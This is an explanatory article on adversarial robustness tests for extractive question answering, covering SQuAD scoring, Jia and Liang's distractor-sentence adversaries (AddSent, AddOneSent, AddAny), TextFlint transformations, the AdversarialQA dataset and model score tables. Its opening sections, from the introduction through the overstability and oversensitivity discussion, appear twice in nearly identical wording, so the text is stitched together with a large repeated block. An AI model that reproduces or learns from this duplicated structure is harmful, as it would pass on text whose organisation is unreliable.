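# Adversarial QA and TextFlint as robustness tests for reading comprehension

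## Reading comprehension scores and what a robustness test adds

Extractive reading comprehension means answering a question by picking a span of words from a given passage. In the late 2010s researchers treated it as a main test of language understanding, and by 2020 the strongest models scored about as high on it as people did. Robustness tests give these models altered or harder material, such as a passage with a misleading sentence added, a reworded sentence, or a question that a person wrote to make a model fail. Scores usually drop, often by a lot. What the drop means depends on what the ordinary score measured.

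These tests use SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) had crowdworkers read Wikipedia paragraphs, write up to five questions on each, and highlight the shortest stretch of text that answered each question. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 articles. Other workers then answered the development and test questions again, so each of those has at least three reference answers.

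One of the sample passages defines precipitation as a product of condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A reader has to find the definition and understand that "under" refers to a cause, not a place. A model can answer with any run of consecutive words in the passage and gets no list of options. A passage of *n* words has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 such runs, or 5,050 for a 100-word passage.

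### Exact match and F1

Rajpurkar and colleagues scored answers in two ways, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the share of predicted answers identical to a reference answer after that clean-up. F1 measures word overlap. Its ingredients are precision, the share of the predicted words that also occur in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the prediction. F1 is their harmonic mean:

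$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference is "Denver Broncos" and a model answers "the Denver Broncos team". The scorer drops the article, leaving three predicted words. Two of them are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words appear in the prediction, so recall is 1. F1 is (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. EM is 0 because "team" is not in the reference. If a question has several references, the scorer takes the highest F1 among them, and the dataset's F1 is the average over questions.

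The gap between EM and F1 can help distinguish between types of error. If a model finds the right place in the passage but starts or ends the answer at the wrong word, it loses EM and keeps most of its F1. It usually loses both when it takes the answer from the wrong sentence.

People also misjudge where an answer starts and ends. To estimate human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second worker's answer to each question as the prediction and the remaining answers as references, which gave 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the test set. Most mismatches came from optional words. For example, "monsoon trough" scores an F1 of 0.67 against "movement of the monsoon trough". For version 1.1 of the dataset, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) reports human scores that round to 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1.

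Models passed that mark within a few years. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a large pre-trained language model, which scored 86.9 EM and 93.6 F1 on the version 1.1 development questions. But "human level" is a modest standard here. The workers who supplied the extra answers in 2016 were advised to spend two minutes on every five questions, and the human score measures how well one worker's highlighted answers match the others'.

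### How matching can produce a high score

These are all in-distribution scores, because the same kind of worker wrote both the training and held-out questions, following the same instructions. So any pattern that helps a model on the training questions will probably help it on the held-out ones, even if the pattern has nothing to do with understanding.

The sentence containing the answer tends to share words with the question, and the question tends to reveal the answer's type (a person, a date, a place). In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) combined these patterns into a heuristic that looks for a span of the expected type whose surrounding text matches the question. They used the heuristic to guide the design of a simple neural system, FastQA, and found it competitive with more complicated systems of the time.

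*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) includes a question that a system can answer using the heuristic alone: "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" The passage names two quarterbacks, Peyton Manning and John Elway, but only the sentence about Elway contains both "38" and "Super Bowl XXXIII". A system that picks a person's name near those words will correctly answer "John Elway" without understanding who held which record.

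The first SQuAD experiments showed signs of this. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a logistic regression model, a simple statistical classifier, that used features such as the number of matching words and the grammatical label of each candidate span. It picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time but matched the exact answer on only about 40% of questions. On dates, where a passage offers few candidates, it scored 72.1 F1, compared with 93.9 for people. On verb phrases it scored 31.2, compared with 82.4 for people. Its score also fell as the grammar of the question diverged from that of the answer sentence, while the human score stayed level. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested measuring this decline to check whether a model generalises in the right way. This is already a robustness test of sorts, but it uses unaltered questions.

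In the same experiments, however, a baseline that chose answer spans mainly by how many words their sentence shared with the question reached only 20 F1. Later neural models must have learned something much better than this, but researchers disagree about what they learned.

*Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2021) collected later evidence that more than 90% of SQuAD questions need only a single sentence of the passage, and that models trained on SQuAD keep their predictions even after some of the question's words are deleted. It also reports that, across twelve reading datasets, a method can answer a large share of the questions by looking at the first few words of the question and its similarity to the passage. By 2022, suspicion of such biases was common enough that *MRCLens* (Zhong, Wang and Xing, 2022) offered a toolkit to detect them before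 anyone trains a full model. However, Bartolo and colleagues chose SQuAD partly because models that see only the passage or only the question do poorly on it, which is not true of every reading dataset. A model therefore does have to connect question and passage to do well on SQuAD, though the connection may be shallow.

### Adversarial accuracy and its two conditions

More held-out questions of the same kind cannot show whether a model reads carefully, because a shallow reader would answer most of them the same way as a careful one. A robustness test adds cases where their answers would differ. Jia and Liang appended a sentence to the Super Bowl passage: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The sentence contains a quarterback, a number and a bowl with a Roman numeral, but it is irrelevant to the question. An ensemble of BiDAF models, a neural reading system from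 2016, answered "John Elway" before the addition and "Jeff Dean" after it.

Their definitions make this general. An example consists of a passage *p*, a question *q* and a reference answer *a*. For a model *f* and a test set *D*, the standard accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big((p,q,a), f\big)$$

where *v* is the F1 between the reference answer and the model's answer. An adversary *A* is a function that takes an example, and optionally the model as well, and returns an altered example (*p′*, *q′*, *a′*). The adversarial accuracy is the same average over the altered examples:

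$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f), f\big)$$

Jia and Liang require the altered example to be valid and close to the original. It is valid if a person would judge the answer *a′* correct for the question *q′* given the passage *p′*. Validity is easier to state and check, since one can show people the altered passage and see what they answer. Closeness has no agreed measure for text, and Jia and Liang left "close" undefined. With images, researchers can limit how much each pixel changes, but changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The closeness condition is still useful because a lower score has few possible causes if the altered example differs from the original only by one added sentence.

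TextFlint, a toolkit from Fudan University, alters existing test sets by rule and compares scores before and after. In *TextFlint* (2021), the toolkit's developers, Gui, Wang and colleagues, had people rate samples of original and altered text for plausibility and grammaticality on a scale of 1 to 5. A passage can do well on both ratings even if the stored answer is no longer correct, so high ratings don't establish that a test question is still valid.

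Giving the adversary access to the model, the optional *f* in its definition, can substantially change the score. Suppose a question has three valid variants and a model answers two of them correctly. An adversary that picks a variant at random gives the model an expected score of 67, while one that tries all three and keeps the one the model does worst on gives it 0. Jia and Liang built both kinds. TextFlint alters examples with rules, called transformations, that never query the model, so it tests every model on the same altered text.

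The two tests can also average over different examples. If Jia and Liang's procedure yields no usable sentence for a question, it keeps the original example in the average. TextFlint's code for inserting a distractor returns nothing in that case, so its average excludes the example. This makes TextFlint's score drops look somewhat larger than Jia and Liang's would for the same weakness. Neither figure measures how much of a drop goes beyond what the model's ordinary score predicts, which researchers call effective robustness.

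### Overstability and oversensitivity

A model can fail an altered example in two opposite ways, and another of Jia and Liang's examples can illustrate both. In the passage, Nikola Tesla's uncles raise money in January 1880 to help him leave Gospić for Prague. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the answer is "Prague".

Suppose the question is where Tesla moved in 1880, and the sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" is added to the passage. The answer is still Prague, because the added sentence is about a different person and year. A model that switches to "Chicago" has treated the sentence as if it were about Tesla in 1880. This error is called overstability, which means failing to respond to a change that alters meaning.

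If that sentence is left out and the original is reworded to say that the uncles "raised the funds he needed to move from Gospić to Prague", the facts stay the same. A model that then switches its answer from "Prague" to "Gospić" is oversensitive, meaning that it changes its answer after an edit that does not alter the meaning. The classic adversarial images, in which invisible noise makes a classifier mislabel a picture, also exploit oversensitivity. Jia and Liang chose not to copy that approach for text because, they argued, most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and generating accurate paraphrases was hard in 2017.

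A good result on either oversensitivity or overstability is weak evidence about the other. A model that gave the same answer however the passage was changed would never be oversensitive, but it would be completely overstable. *DuReader_robust* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) measured the two separately on Chinese text, using a narrower definition of oversensitivity that covers only reworded questions. A large RoBERTa model scored 84.2 F1 on the ordinary test set, 75.2 on the oversensitivity questions and 47.0 on the overstability questions. I would not use the last two scores to judge the relative size of the two weaknesses, because every overstability question had to fool a model to be included, and only half of the oversensitivity questions did.

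## Reading comprehension scores and what a robustness test adds

Extractive reading comprehension means answering a question by picking a span of words from a given passage. In the late 2010s researchers used it as a main measure of language understanding, and by 2020 the strongest models scored about as high on it as people did. Robustness tests run such a model on altered or harder material, such as a passage with a misleading sentence added, a reworded sentence, or a question that a person wrote to make a model fail. Scores usually drop, often by a lot. What the drop means depends on what the ordinary score measured.

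These tests use SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowdworkers read paragraphs from Wikipedia, wrote up to five questions on each, and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each question. The dataset has 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 articles. Other workers also answered the development and test questions, so each of those questions has at least three reference answers.

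One sample passage defines precipitation as a product of condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A reader has to find the definition and take "under" to refer to a cause, not a place. A model gets no list of options, and any run of consecutive words in the passage could be the answer. A passage of *n* words has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 such runs, or 5,050 if *n* is 100.

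### Exact match and F1

Rajpurkar and colleagues scored answers in two ways, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the share of predicted answers identical to a reference answer after that clean-up. F1 measures word overlap. Its ingredients are precision, the share of the predicted words that also occur in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the prediction. F1 is their harmonic mean:

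$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference is "Denver Broncos" and a model answers "the Denver Broncos team". The scorer drops the article, leaving three predicted words, two of which are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words appear in the prediction, so recall is 1. F1 is then (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. Exact match (EM) is 0 because the prediction contains the extra word "team". If a question has several references, the scorer takes the highest F1 among them. The dataset score is the average over questions.

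The gap between EM and F1 partly reflects the kind of error a model makes. A model that finds the right place but gets the answer's boundaries wrong loses EM and keeps most of its F1, while one that picks an answer from the wrong sentence usually loses both.

People also differ on where an answer starts and ends. Rajpurkar and colleagues estimated human performance by treating the second worker's answer to each question as the prediction and the remaining answers as references. This gave 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the test set. Most mismatches came from optional words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", which scores 0.67 F1. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives human scores of 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1 for version 1.1 of the dataset.

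Models passed that mark within a few years. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a large pre-trained language model, to 86.9 EM and 93.6 F1 on the version 1.1 development questions. But "human level" is a modest standard here. The workers who supplied the extra answers in 2016 had a recommended pace of five questions every two minutes, and the human score measures how well one worker's highlighted answers agree with the others'.

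### How matching can produce a high score

These scores are all in-distribution, meaning that the same kind of worker wrote both the training questions and the held-out questions, under the same instructions. So any regularity that helps a model on the training questions will probably help it on the held-out ones, even if it has nothing to do with understanding.

The sentence containing the answer tends to share words with the question, and the question tends to indicate the answer's type (a person, a date, a place). In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) turned these regularities into a heuristic of looking for a span of the expected type whose surrounding text matches the question. They used it to guide the design of a simple neural system, FastQA, and found it competitive with more complicated systems of the time.

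*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) includes a question that the heuristic can answer: "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" The passage names two quarterbacks, Peyton Manning and John Elway, but only the sentence about Elway contains both "38" and "Super Bowl XXXIII". A system that looks for a person's name near those words will correctly answer "John Elway" without understanding who held which record.

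The first SQuAD experiments showed signs of this. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a simple statistical classifier, a logistic regression model, using features such as the frequency of matching words and the grammatical label of each candidate span. It picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time but matched the exact answer on only about 40% of questions. It scored 72.1 F1 on dates, where a passage offers few candidates, and 31.2 on verb phrases, compared with human scores of 93.9 and 82.4. Its score also fell as the grammar of the question diverged from that of the answer sentence, while the human score stayed level. They suggested measuring this decline to check whether a model generalises in the right way. This check is a kind of robustness test that uses unaltered questions.

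In the same experiments, though, a baseline that chose spans by word overlap with the question reached only 20 F1. The neural models that followed must have learned something much better than word overlap, but researchers disagree about what it is.

*Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2021) collects later evidence that more than 90% of SQuAD questions need only one sentence of the passage, and that models trained on SQuAD keep their predictions even after some of the question's words are deleted. Across twelve reading datasets, a method that uses the first few words of a question and the question's similarity to the passage can answer a large part of the questions. By 2022, suspicion of such shortcuts was common enough that *MRCLens* (Zhong, Wang and Xing, 2022) offered a toolkit to detect these biases before anyone trains a full model. However, Bartolo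 and colleagues chose SQuAD partly because models that see only the passage or only the question do poorly on it, unlike on fill-in-the-blank datasets. A model does have to connect question and passage to do well on SQuAD, though it may do so shallowly.

### Adversarial accuracy and its two conditions

A robustness test adds cases that a shallow reader and a careful one answer differently. More held-out questions of the same kind cannot distinguish them, because both give the same answers to most of those questions. Jia and Liang appended a sentence to the Super Bowl passage: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The sentence mentions a quarterback, a number and a bowl with a Roman numeral, but it has no bearing on the question. An ensemble of BiDAF models, a neural reading system from 2016, answered "John Elway" before the addition and "Jeff Dean" after it.

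Their definitions make this general. An example consists of a passage *p*, a question *q* and a reference answer *a*. For a model *f* and a test set *D*, the standard accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big((p,q,a), f\big)$$

where *v* is the F1 between the reference answer and the model's answer. An adversary *A* is a function that takes an example, and optionally the model as well, and returns an altered example (*p′*, *q′*, *a′*). The adversarial accuracy is the same average over the altered examples:

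$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f), f\big)$$

Jia and Liang require the adversary's altered example to be valid and close to the original. It is valid if a person would judge *a′* the correct answer to *q′* given *p′*. Validity is easier to check, since one can show people the altered passage and see what they answer. Closeness has no agreed measure for text, and Jia and Liang left "close" undefined. With images, researchers can limit how much each pixel changes, but in text a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The closeness condition is still useful because a lower score has few possible causes if the altered example differs from the original only by one added sentence.

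TextFlint is a toolkit from Fudan University that alters existing test sets by rule and compares scores before and after. In *TextFlint*, Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) had people rate samples of original and altered text for plausibility and grammaticality on a scale of 1 to 5. A passage can do well on both ratings even if the stored answer is no longer correct, so high ratings don't establish that a test item is valid.

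The adversary's definition includes an optional *f*, the model being tested, and using it can greatly change the score. Suppose a question has three valid variants and a model answers two of them correctly. An adversary that picks a variant at random gives the model an expected score of 67. An adversary that tries all three on the model and keeps the one it does worst on gives it 0. Jia and Liang built both kinds. TextFlint's transformations, its rules for altering examples, never query the model, so every model gets the same altered text.

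The averages can also cover different examples. If Jia and Liang's procedure produces no usable sentence for a question, it keeps the original example in the average. TextFlint's code for inserting a distractor returns nothing in that case, so the example is left out. Other things being equal, this makes TextFlint's drops larger, because its average includes no unchanged examples. Neither figure shows how much of a drop goes beyond what the model's ordinary score predicts, which researchers call effective robustness.

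### Overstability and oversensitivity

A model can fail an altered example in two opposite ways, which are easiest to see on one passage. Another of Jia and Liang's examples uses a passage about how Nikola Tesla's uncles raised money in January 1880 to help him leave Gospić for Prague. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the answer is "Prague".

Adding the sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" doesn't change the answer from Prague, because the person and year are different. A model that switches to "Chicago" has treated the sentence as if it were about Tesla in 1880. This failure to distinguish text whose meaning has changed is called overstability.

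If that sentence is left out and the original is reworded so that the uncles "raised the funds he needed to move from Gospić to Prague", the facts stay the same. A model that switches its answer from "Prague" to "Gospić" is showing oversensitivity, which means changing an answer after an edit that does not alter meaning. The classic adversarial images, in which invisible noise makes a classifier mislabel a picture, also exploit oversensitivity. Jia and Liang chose not to copy that approach for text because, they argued, most edits to a sentence do change its meaning, and accurate paraphrases were hard to generate in 2017.

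A good result on oversensitivity is weak evidence about overstability, and vice versa. A model that gave the same answer however the passage was changed would never be oversensitive, but it would be as overstable as possible. *DuReader_robust* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) measured the two separately on Chinese text, with a narrower definition of oversensitivity that covers only reworded questions. A large RoBERTa model scored 84.2 F1 on the ordinary test set, 75.2 on the oversensitivity questions and 47.0 on the overstability questions. Some of the gap between the last two scores probably comes from how the questions were selected, because every overstability question had to make a model answer wrongly to be included, and only half of the oversensitivity questions did.

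Tang and colleagues also object to altered text itself because it rarely appears in real applications, so they took their passages from Baidu search results. For the overstability part, however, they had linguists write new questions that overlap with a misleading span, so that part is not entirely natural.

### Three ways to build a test

Adding text to an example does not change the sentence that contains the answer, so the altered example remains valid as long as the added text does not contradict that answer. Such additions usually test for overstability.

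Rewording a question or reordering a passage tests for oversensitivity. In TextFlint's example, "Where was Super Bowl 50 held?" becomes "Where did Super Bowl 50 take place?" Another TextFlint rule moves a sentence that does not contain the answer to the beginning or end of the passage. Validity is harder to guarantee with these changes, because a paraphrase can change the meaning and a moved sentence can leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to.

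The remaining option is to have people write new questions. Bartolo and colleagues did this with a model in the loop. Annotators wrote a question on a SQuAD passage, saw whether a model could answer it, and kept trying until it could not. These questions are not altered versions of existing ones, so a low score may reflect shallow reading or harder questions. People also do worse on them than on ordinary questions. To check validity, Bartolo and colleagues gave each development and test question to three more people and discarded it if none of them matched the original answer.

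| Test | What changes | Does the builder consult a model? | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent (Jia and Liang) | Adds a distractor sentence at the end of the passage | Yes, the model under test | Overstability |
| AddOneSent (Jia and Liang) | Adds a distractor sentence at the end of the passage | No | Overstability |
| AddSentDiverse (TextFlint) | Adds a distractor sentence before the answer sentence | No | Overstability |
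| PerturbAnswer (TextFlint) | Rewords the passage around the answer | No | Oversensitivity |
| PerturbQuestion (TextFlint) | Rewords the question | No | Oversensitivity |
| ModifyPos (TextFlint) | Moves a sentence without the answer | No | Oversensitivity to position |
| AdversarialQA (Bartolo and colleagues) | Replaces the questions with new ones | Yes: BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa during writing | Whatever weakness the annotators find |

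### Two datasets called "Adversarial QA"

Papers use "Adversarial QA" both for Jia and Liang's examples and for Bartolo and colleagues' questions, which have little in common beyond SQuAD. Adversarial SQuAD is the clearer name for Jia and Liang's set. Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, lists it as "squad_adversarial", with 3,560 question-answer pairs for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent, all from SQuAD's development set.

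AdversarialQA, written as one word, is the usual name for the questions that Bartolo and colleagues collected. Its three parts, $D_{\text{BiDAF}}$, $D_{\text{BERT}}$ and $D_{\text{RoBERTa}}$, are named after the model that the annotators had to beat. Each part has 10,000 training questions, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. If a paper mentions only "Adversarial QA", these labels indicate that it used Bartolo's set, and scores for AddSent or AddOneSent indicate that it used Jia and Liang's.

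## Adversarial SQuAD: distractor sentences added to the end of a passage

AddSent and AddOneSent, the two parts of Adversarial SQuAD, use the same pool of distractor sentences but differ in how they pick one. Jia and Liang also built two cruder adversaries, AddAny and AddCommon, which append ungrammatical strings of words. All four turn an example (*p*, *q*, *a*), made up of a passage, question and answer, into (*p* + *s*, *q*, *a*), where *s* is the added text.

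Jia and Liang always add the distractor at the end of the passage, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. A distractor at the start would appear where readers expect a topic sentence, and one in the middle could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

### Writing a distractor in four steps

Jia and Liang illustrate the procedure with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

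Step 1 changes the question so that a statement made from it will be about something else. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It replaces names and numbers with a nearby word in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", so the question becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program finds no word to change, it stops and leaves the example unchanged.

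Step 2 supplies a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, mostly from the name and part-of-speech labels assigned by a standard language-processing package, and chose one fake answer for each type by hand. The package labels the correct answer to the ABC question as a proper noun but not as a specific kind of name, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park". The fake answer for a person is "Jeff Dean", which is why the quarterback has that name.

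In step 3, about 50 handwritten rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. The rule for questions that begin with "what" or "which" and a noun phrase produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." This sentence is odd but grammatical. Many others are ungrammatical because the rules don't cover every kind of question and the parser makes mistakes.

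In step 4, five crowdworkers independently edit each distractor sentence to fix its errors. Three more then remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer, leaving between zero and five sentences.

AddSent then tries every surviving sentence on the model under test and keeps the one that hurts it most. If *S* is the set of approved sentences for an example, the model's score on that example is

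$$\min_{s \in S} v\big((p+s,\, q,\, a),\, f\big)$$

where *v* is again the F1 score. AddOneSent picks one sentence from *S* at random, so every model gets the same one.

When *S* is empty, the unaltered example goes into the average. The published AddOneSent file has 1,787 question-answer pairs, which would fit 1,000 original questions plus 787 altered ones. If that reading is right, about a fifth of the questions got no distractor, so the averages below understate the drop on the questions that did.

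### AddAny and AddCommon

AddAny doesn't require the added text to be a sentence. It searches for any ten words that make the model fail, starting with ten chosen at random from the 1,000 most frequent words in a standard English corpus. It then goes through the ten positions in random order. At each one it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever word makes the model do worst.

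"Worst" here does not refer to the F1 of the model's single best answer, which would be a poor guide because most one-word changes leave that answer as it was. AddAny uses the expected F1 over all the answers the model considers:

$$\sum_{\hat{a}} P_f(\hat{a} \mid p+s,\, q)\; F_1(a, \hat{a})$$

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and swapping one word lowers this to 0.7. The model still answers correctly, but the expected F1 has probably gone down, so the search keeps the new word and tries further swaps with it in place.

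The search ends as soon as the model's best answer has an F1 of 0. Otherwise it makes six passes over the ten positions. After the third pass, it adds four new random strings and works on all five in parallel. For a ten-word question, one pass over one string takes up to 10 × 30 = 300 queries to the model, so a search that never succeeds takes about 5,400.

AddCommon runs the same search as AddAny but leaves the question's words out of the candidate list. Jia and Liang included it to see whether a model would still fail if the added words were not taken from the question.

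The four adversaries therefore need very different access to the model. The table gives average F1 scores for the four systems that Jia and Liang tested against all four adversaries. These are the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and of Match-LSTM, another neural reader of the time.

| Adversary | Added text | Access to the model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 75.7 |
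| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, picked at random | None | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The most harmful of up to five approved sentences | Its answers, for up to five queries | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Its answer probabilities, for up to thousands of queries | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten words, common or from the question | Its answer probabilities, for up to thousands of queries | 6.7 |

AddAny almost completely defeats these models. Most of its strength comes from the question's words, since AddCommon runs the same search using only common words and leaves the average at 46.1. It is still strange that ten common words with no deliberate connection to the question lower the average by almost 30 points. Jia and Liang describe the weakness behind their adversaries as overstability, which fits AddSent well but AddCommon less well, because a meaningless string adds no new claim for the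 model to confuse with the original one. Changing the answer because of such a string looks more like oversensitivity.

### How sixteen models did

Jia and Liang used the SQuAD development set because the test set is not public. They sampled 1,000 questions at random because AddAny and AddCommon are slow to run, and the drops in performance are large enough to detect with that many questions.

Jia and Liang developed the adversaries on the four BiDAF and Match-LSTM systems, then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve published models they had not used during development, to check whether the distractors only exploit a quirk of those two architectures. They did not run AddAny on the twelve because it requires output probabilities, which some of those models don't provide.

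Across all sixteen models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent. No model scored above 47, and the logistic regression baseline from the original SQuAD experiments scored lowest, at 23.2. Under AddOneSent, the average was 46.6. Most of the drop under AddSent, about 29 of 39 points, therefore comes from adding a random approved sentence, and the other 10 come from picking the most harmful one.

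### How people did

These drops only count against the models if the added sentences leave the correct answers unchanged. For each original and altered passage, Jia and Liang had three crowdworkers copy the answer from the text, then took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 F1 on the original questions, 89.2 on AddOneSent and 79.5 on AddSent.

The AddSent figure overstates how much the distractors confused people. AddSent takes the worst result over as many as five versions of a question, so a careless mistake on any one of them counts as a failure. Suppose that a group of workers gets any question wrong 7.4% of the time for reasons unrelated to the distractor. The chance that three separate groups all get it right is 0.926³, or about 79%, even if nobody is misled. Real mistakes cluster on hard questions, so this calculation somewhat overstates the effect, but chance errors could plausibly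 explain much of the 13-point drop. A model normally gives the same answer each time it reads the same text, so it doesn't have this problem.

People's mistakes support this explanation. When they answered a question correctly with the original passage but wrongly after the sentence was added, they took their wrong answer from that sentence only 27.3% of the time.

AddOneSent uses one version per question, so it is the fairer comparison. People lost 3.4 points on it and the sixteen models lost 29 on average.

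Jia and Liang also read 100 of the AddSent distractors that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble. Only one could pass for an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which left the meaning nearly unchanged. Seven had small grammatical errors, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." The true share of invalid examples is probably below one in a hundred, because a distractor that answers the question is especially likely to fool a model. They found no contradictions in 100 AddAny strings. AddAny would have needed too many queries to run against people, so nobody knows how much those strings would affect human readers.

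### Which questions the models got wrong

To separate the effect of the distractor from ordinary mistakes, Jia and Liang looked at questions that a model had answered exactly right on the original passage. When the four main models failed on these questions under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The failures therefore come mostly from choosing the wrong sentence, not from a general difficulty with longer passages.

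Most wrong answers were about as long as correct ones. In 5.0% of its failures, however, the single BiDAF model gave an answer longer than any reference answer in the development set. BiDAF predicts the start and end of an answer independently, so its answer could start in the original passage and end in the distractor.

In the 100 BiDAF failures that Jia and Liang read, 75 distractors had a different name from the question, 33 had an antonym, and 17 had a different number or date (some had more than one change). These counts don't show that models are worst at telling names apart, since the program may simply change names most often. Checking this would require the same counts for questions the model still answered correctly. Some failures were cruder. When the question was "How does Kenya curb corruption?" and the distractor was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", the model answered "corruption".

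The questions that the models still answered correctly despite the distractor tended to share longer runs of words with the original passage and to be shorter. For the BiDAF ensemble, 41.5% of these questions had four consecutive words in common with the passage, compared with 21.0% of those it failed. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. Jia and Liang attribute the difference in length to step 1. Changing one word of a long question leaves many others in place, so the distractor still closely resembles the question, while changing one content word of a short question can make the distractor irrelevant.

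One would expect both patterns from a model that picks the sentence whose wording best matches the question. If the passage already contains the question almost word for word, the original sentence matches better than the distractor, because step 1 has altered some of those words in the distractor. A correct answer under AddSent is therefore weak evidence that a model understood the passage, since it may only have found a better match elsewhere. A wrong answer taken from the added sentence is more informative, because the model has treated a statement about NBC as a statement about ABC.

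### Whether a distractor that fools one model fools others

AddSent picks the distractor sentence separately for each model, so two models may be tested on different text. Jia and Liang checked how much this matters by testing each of the four main models on the examples selected against the other three.

| Text selected against | BiDAF ensemble's F1 under AddSent | BiDAF ensemble's F1 under AddAny |
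|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 39.1 | 60.9 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 38.7 | 54.8 |
| BiDAF, single | 37.4 | 46.4 |
| BiDAF, ensemble (itself) | 34.2 | 2.7 |

The ensemble scores 46.9 under AddOneSent, which doesn't choose sentences by whether they fool a model. Its score falls to between 37 and 39 on sentences that fooled another model, which is most of the drop to the 34.2 it scores on sentences selected against itself. Some approved sentences are evidently harder than others for all four systems. AddSent scores are therefore roughly comparable between models, but AddOneSent is better for comparisons because every model reads the same text.

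AddAny's strings transfer much less well. The strings that reduce the BiDAF ensemble's score to 2.7 exploit that particular model, and those found by searching against Match-LSTM leave it above 54. Even these transferred strings lower the BiDAF ensemble's score by at least 19 points from the 80.0 it gets with nothing added.

### What the distractors leave untested

AddSent and AddOneSent test only whether a model can tell a sentence that answers the question from one that nearly does. They do not test whether a model is oversensitive to rewording.

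The regularity of the distractors is a bigger limitation. They always come last in the passage, and their fake answers come from a list of 26. A model that never took an answer from the final sentence would avoid nearly all of them, though it would miss the questions whose answers really are there. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on such sentences and suspected it had learned a trick of this kind, because its gains mostly vanished when they moved the distractor to the front and changed the fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) introduced a more varied generator, AddSentDiverse, to address the same concern. AddSent scores are therefore easiest to interpret for models not trained on such sentences.

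The distractors are also unlike normal article text, since few Wikipedia paragraphs about a company end with an unrelated claim about a division of Central Park. AddSent measures how a model behaves when a near-match is present, but doesn't estimate how often a reader would encounter one.

### Scores of pretrained models from 2019 onwards

The 2017 models were trained mostly on SQuAD. Later models, starting with BERT, were trained first on very large amounts of ordinary text and then on SQuAD. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) and *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) report F1 for such models on Adversarial SQuAD. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) reports exact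 match, which gives lower scores, so its rows are not comparable with the others. None of the models in the table had been trained on distractor sentences.

| Model | Measured by | Metric | Unaltered SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, single | Jia and Liang, 2017 | F1 | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
| BERT-base | Liu and colleagues, 2020 | F1 | 88.4 | not reported | 49.9 |
| BERT-large | Liu and colleagues, 2020 | F1 | 90.6 | not reported | 60.2 |
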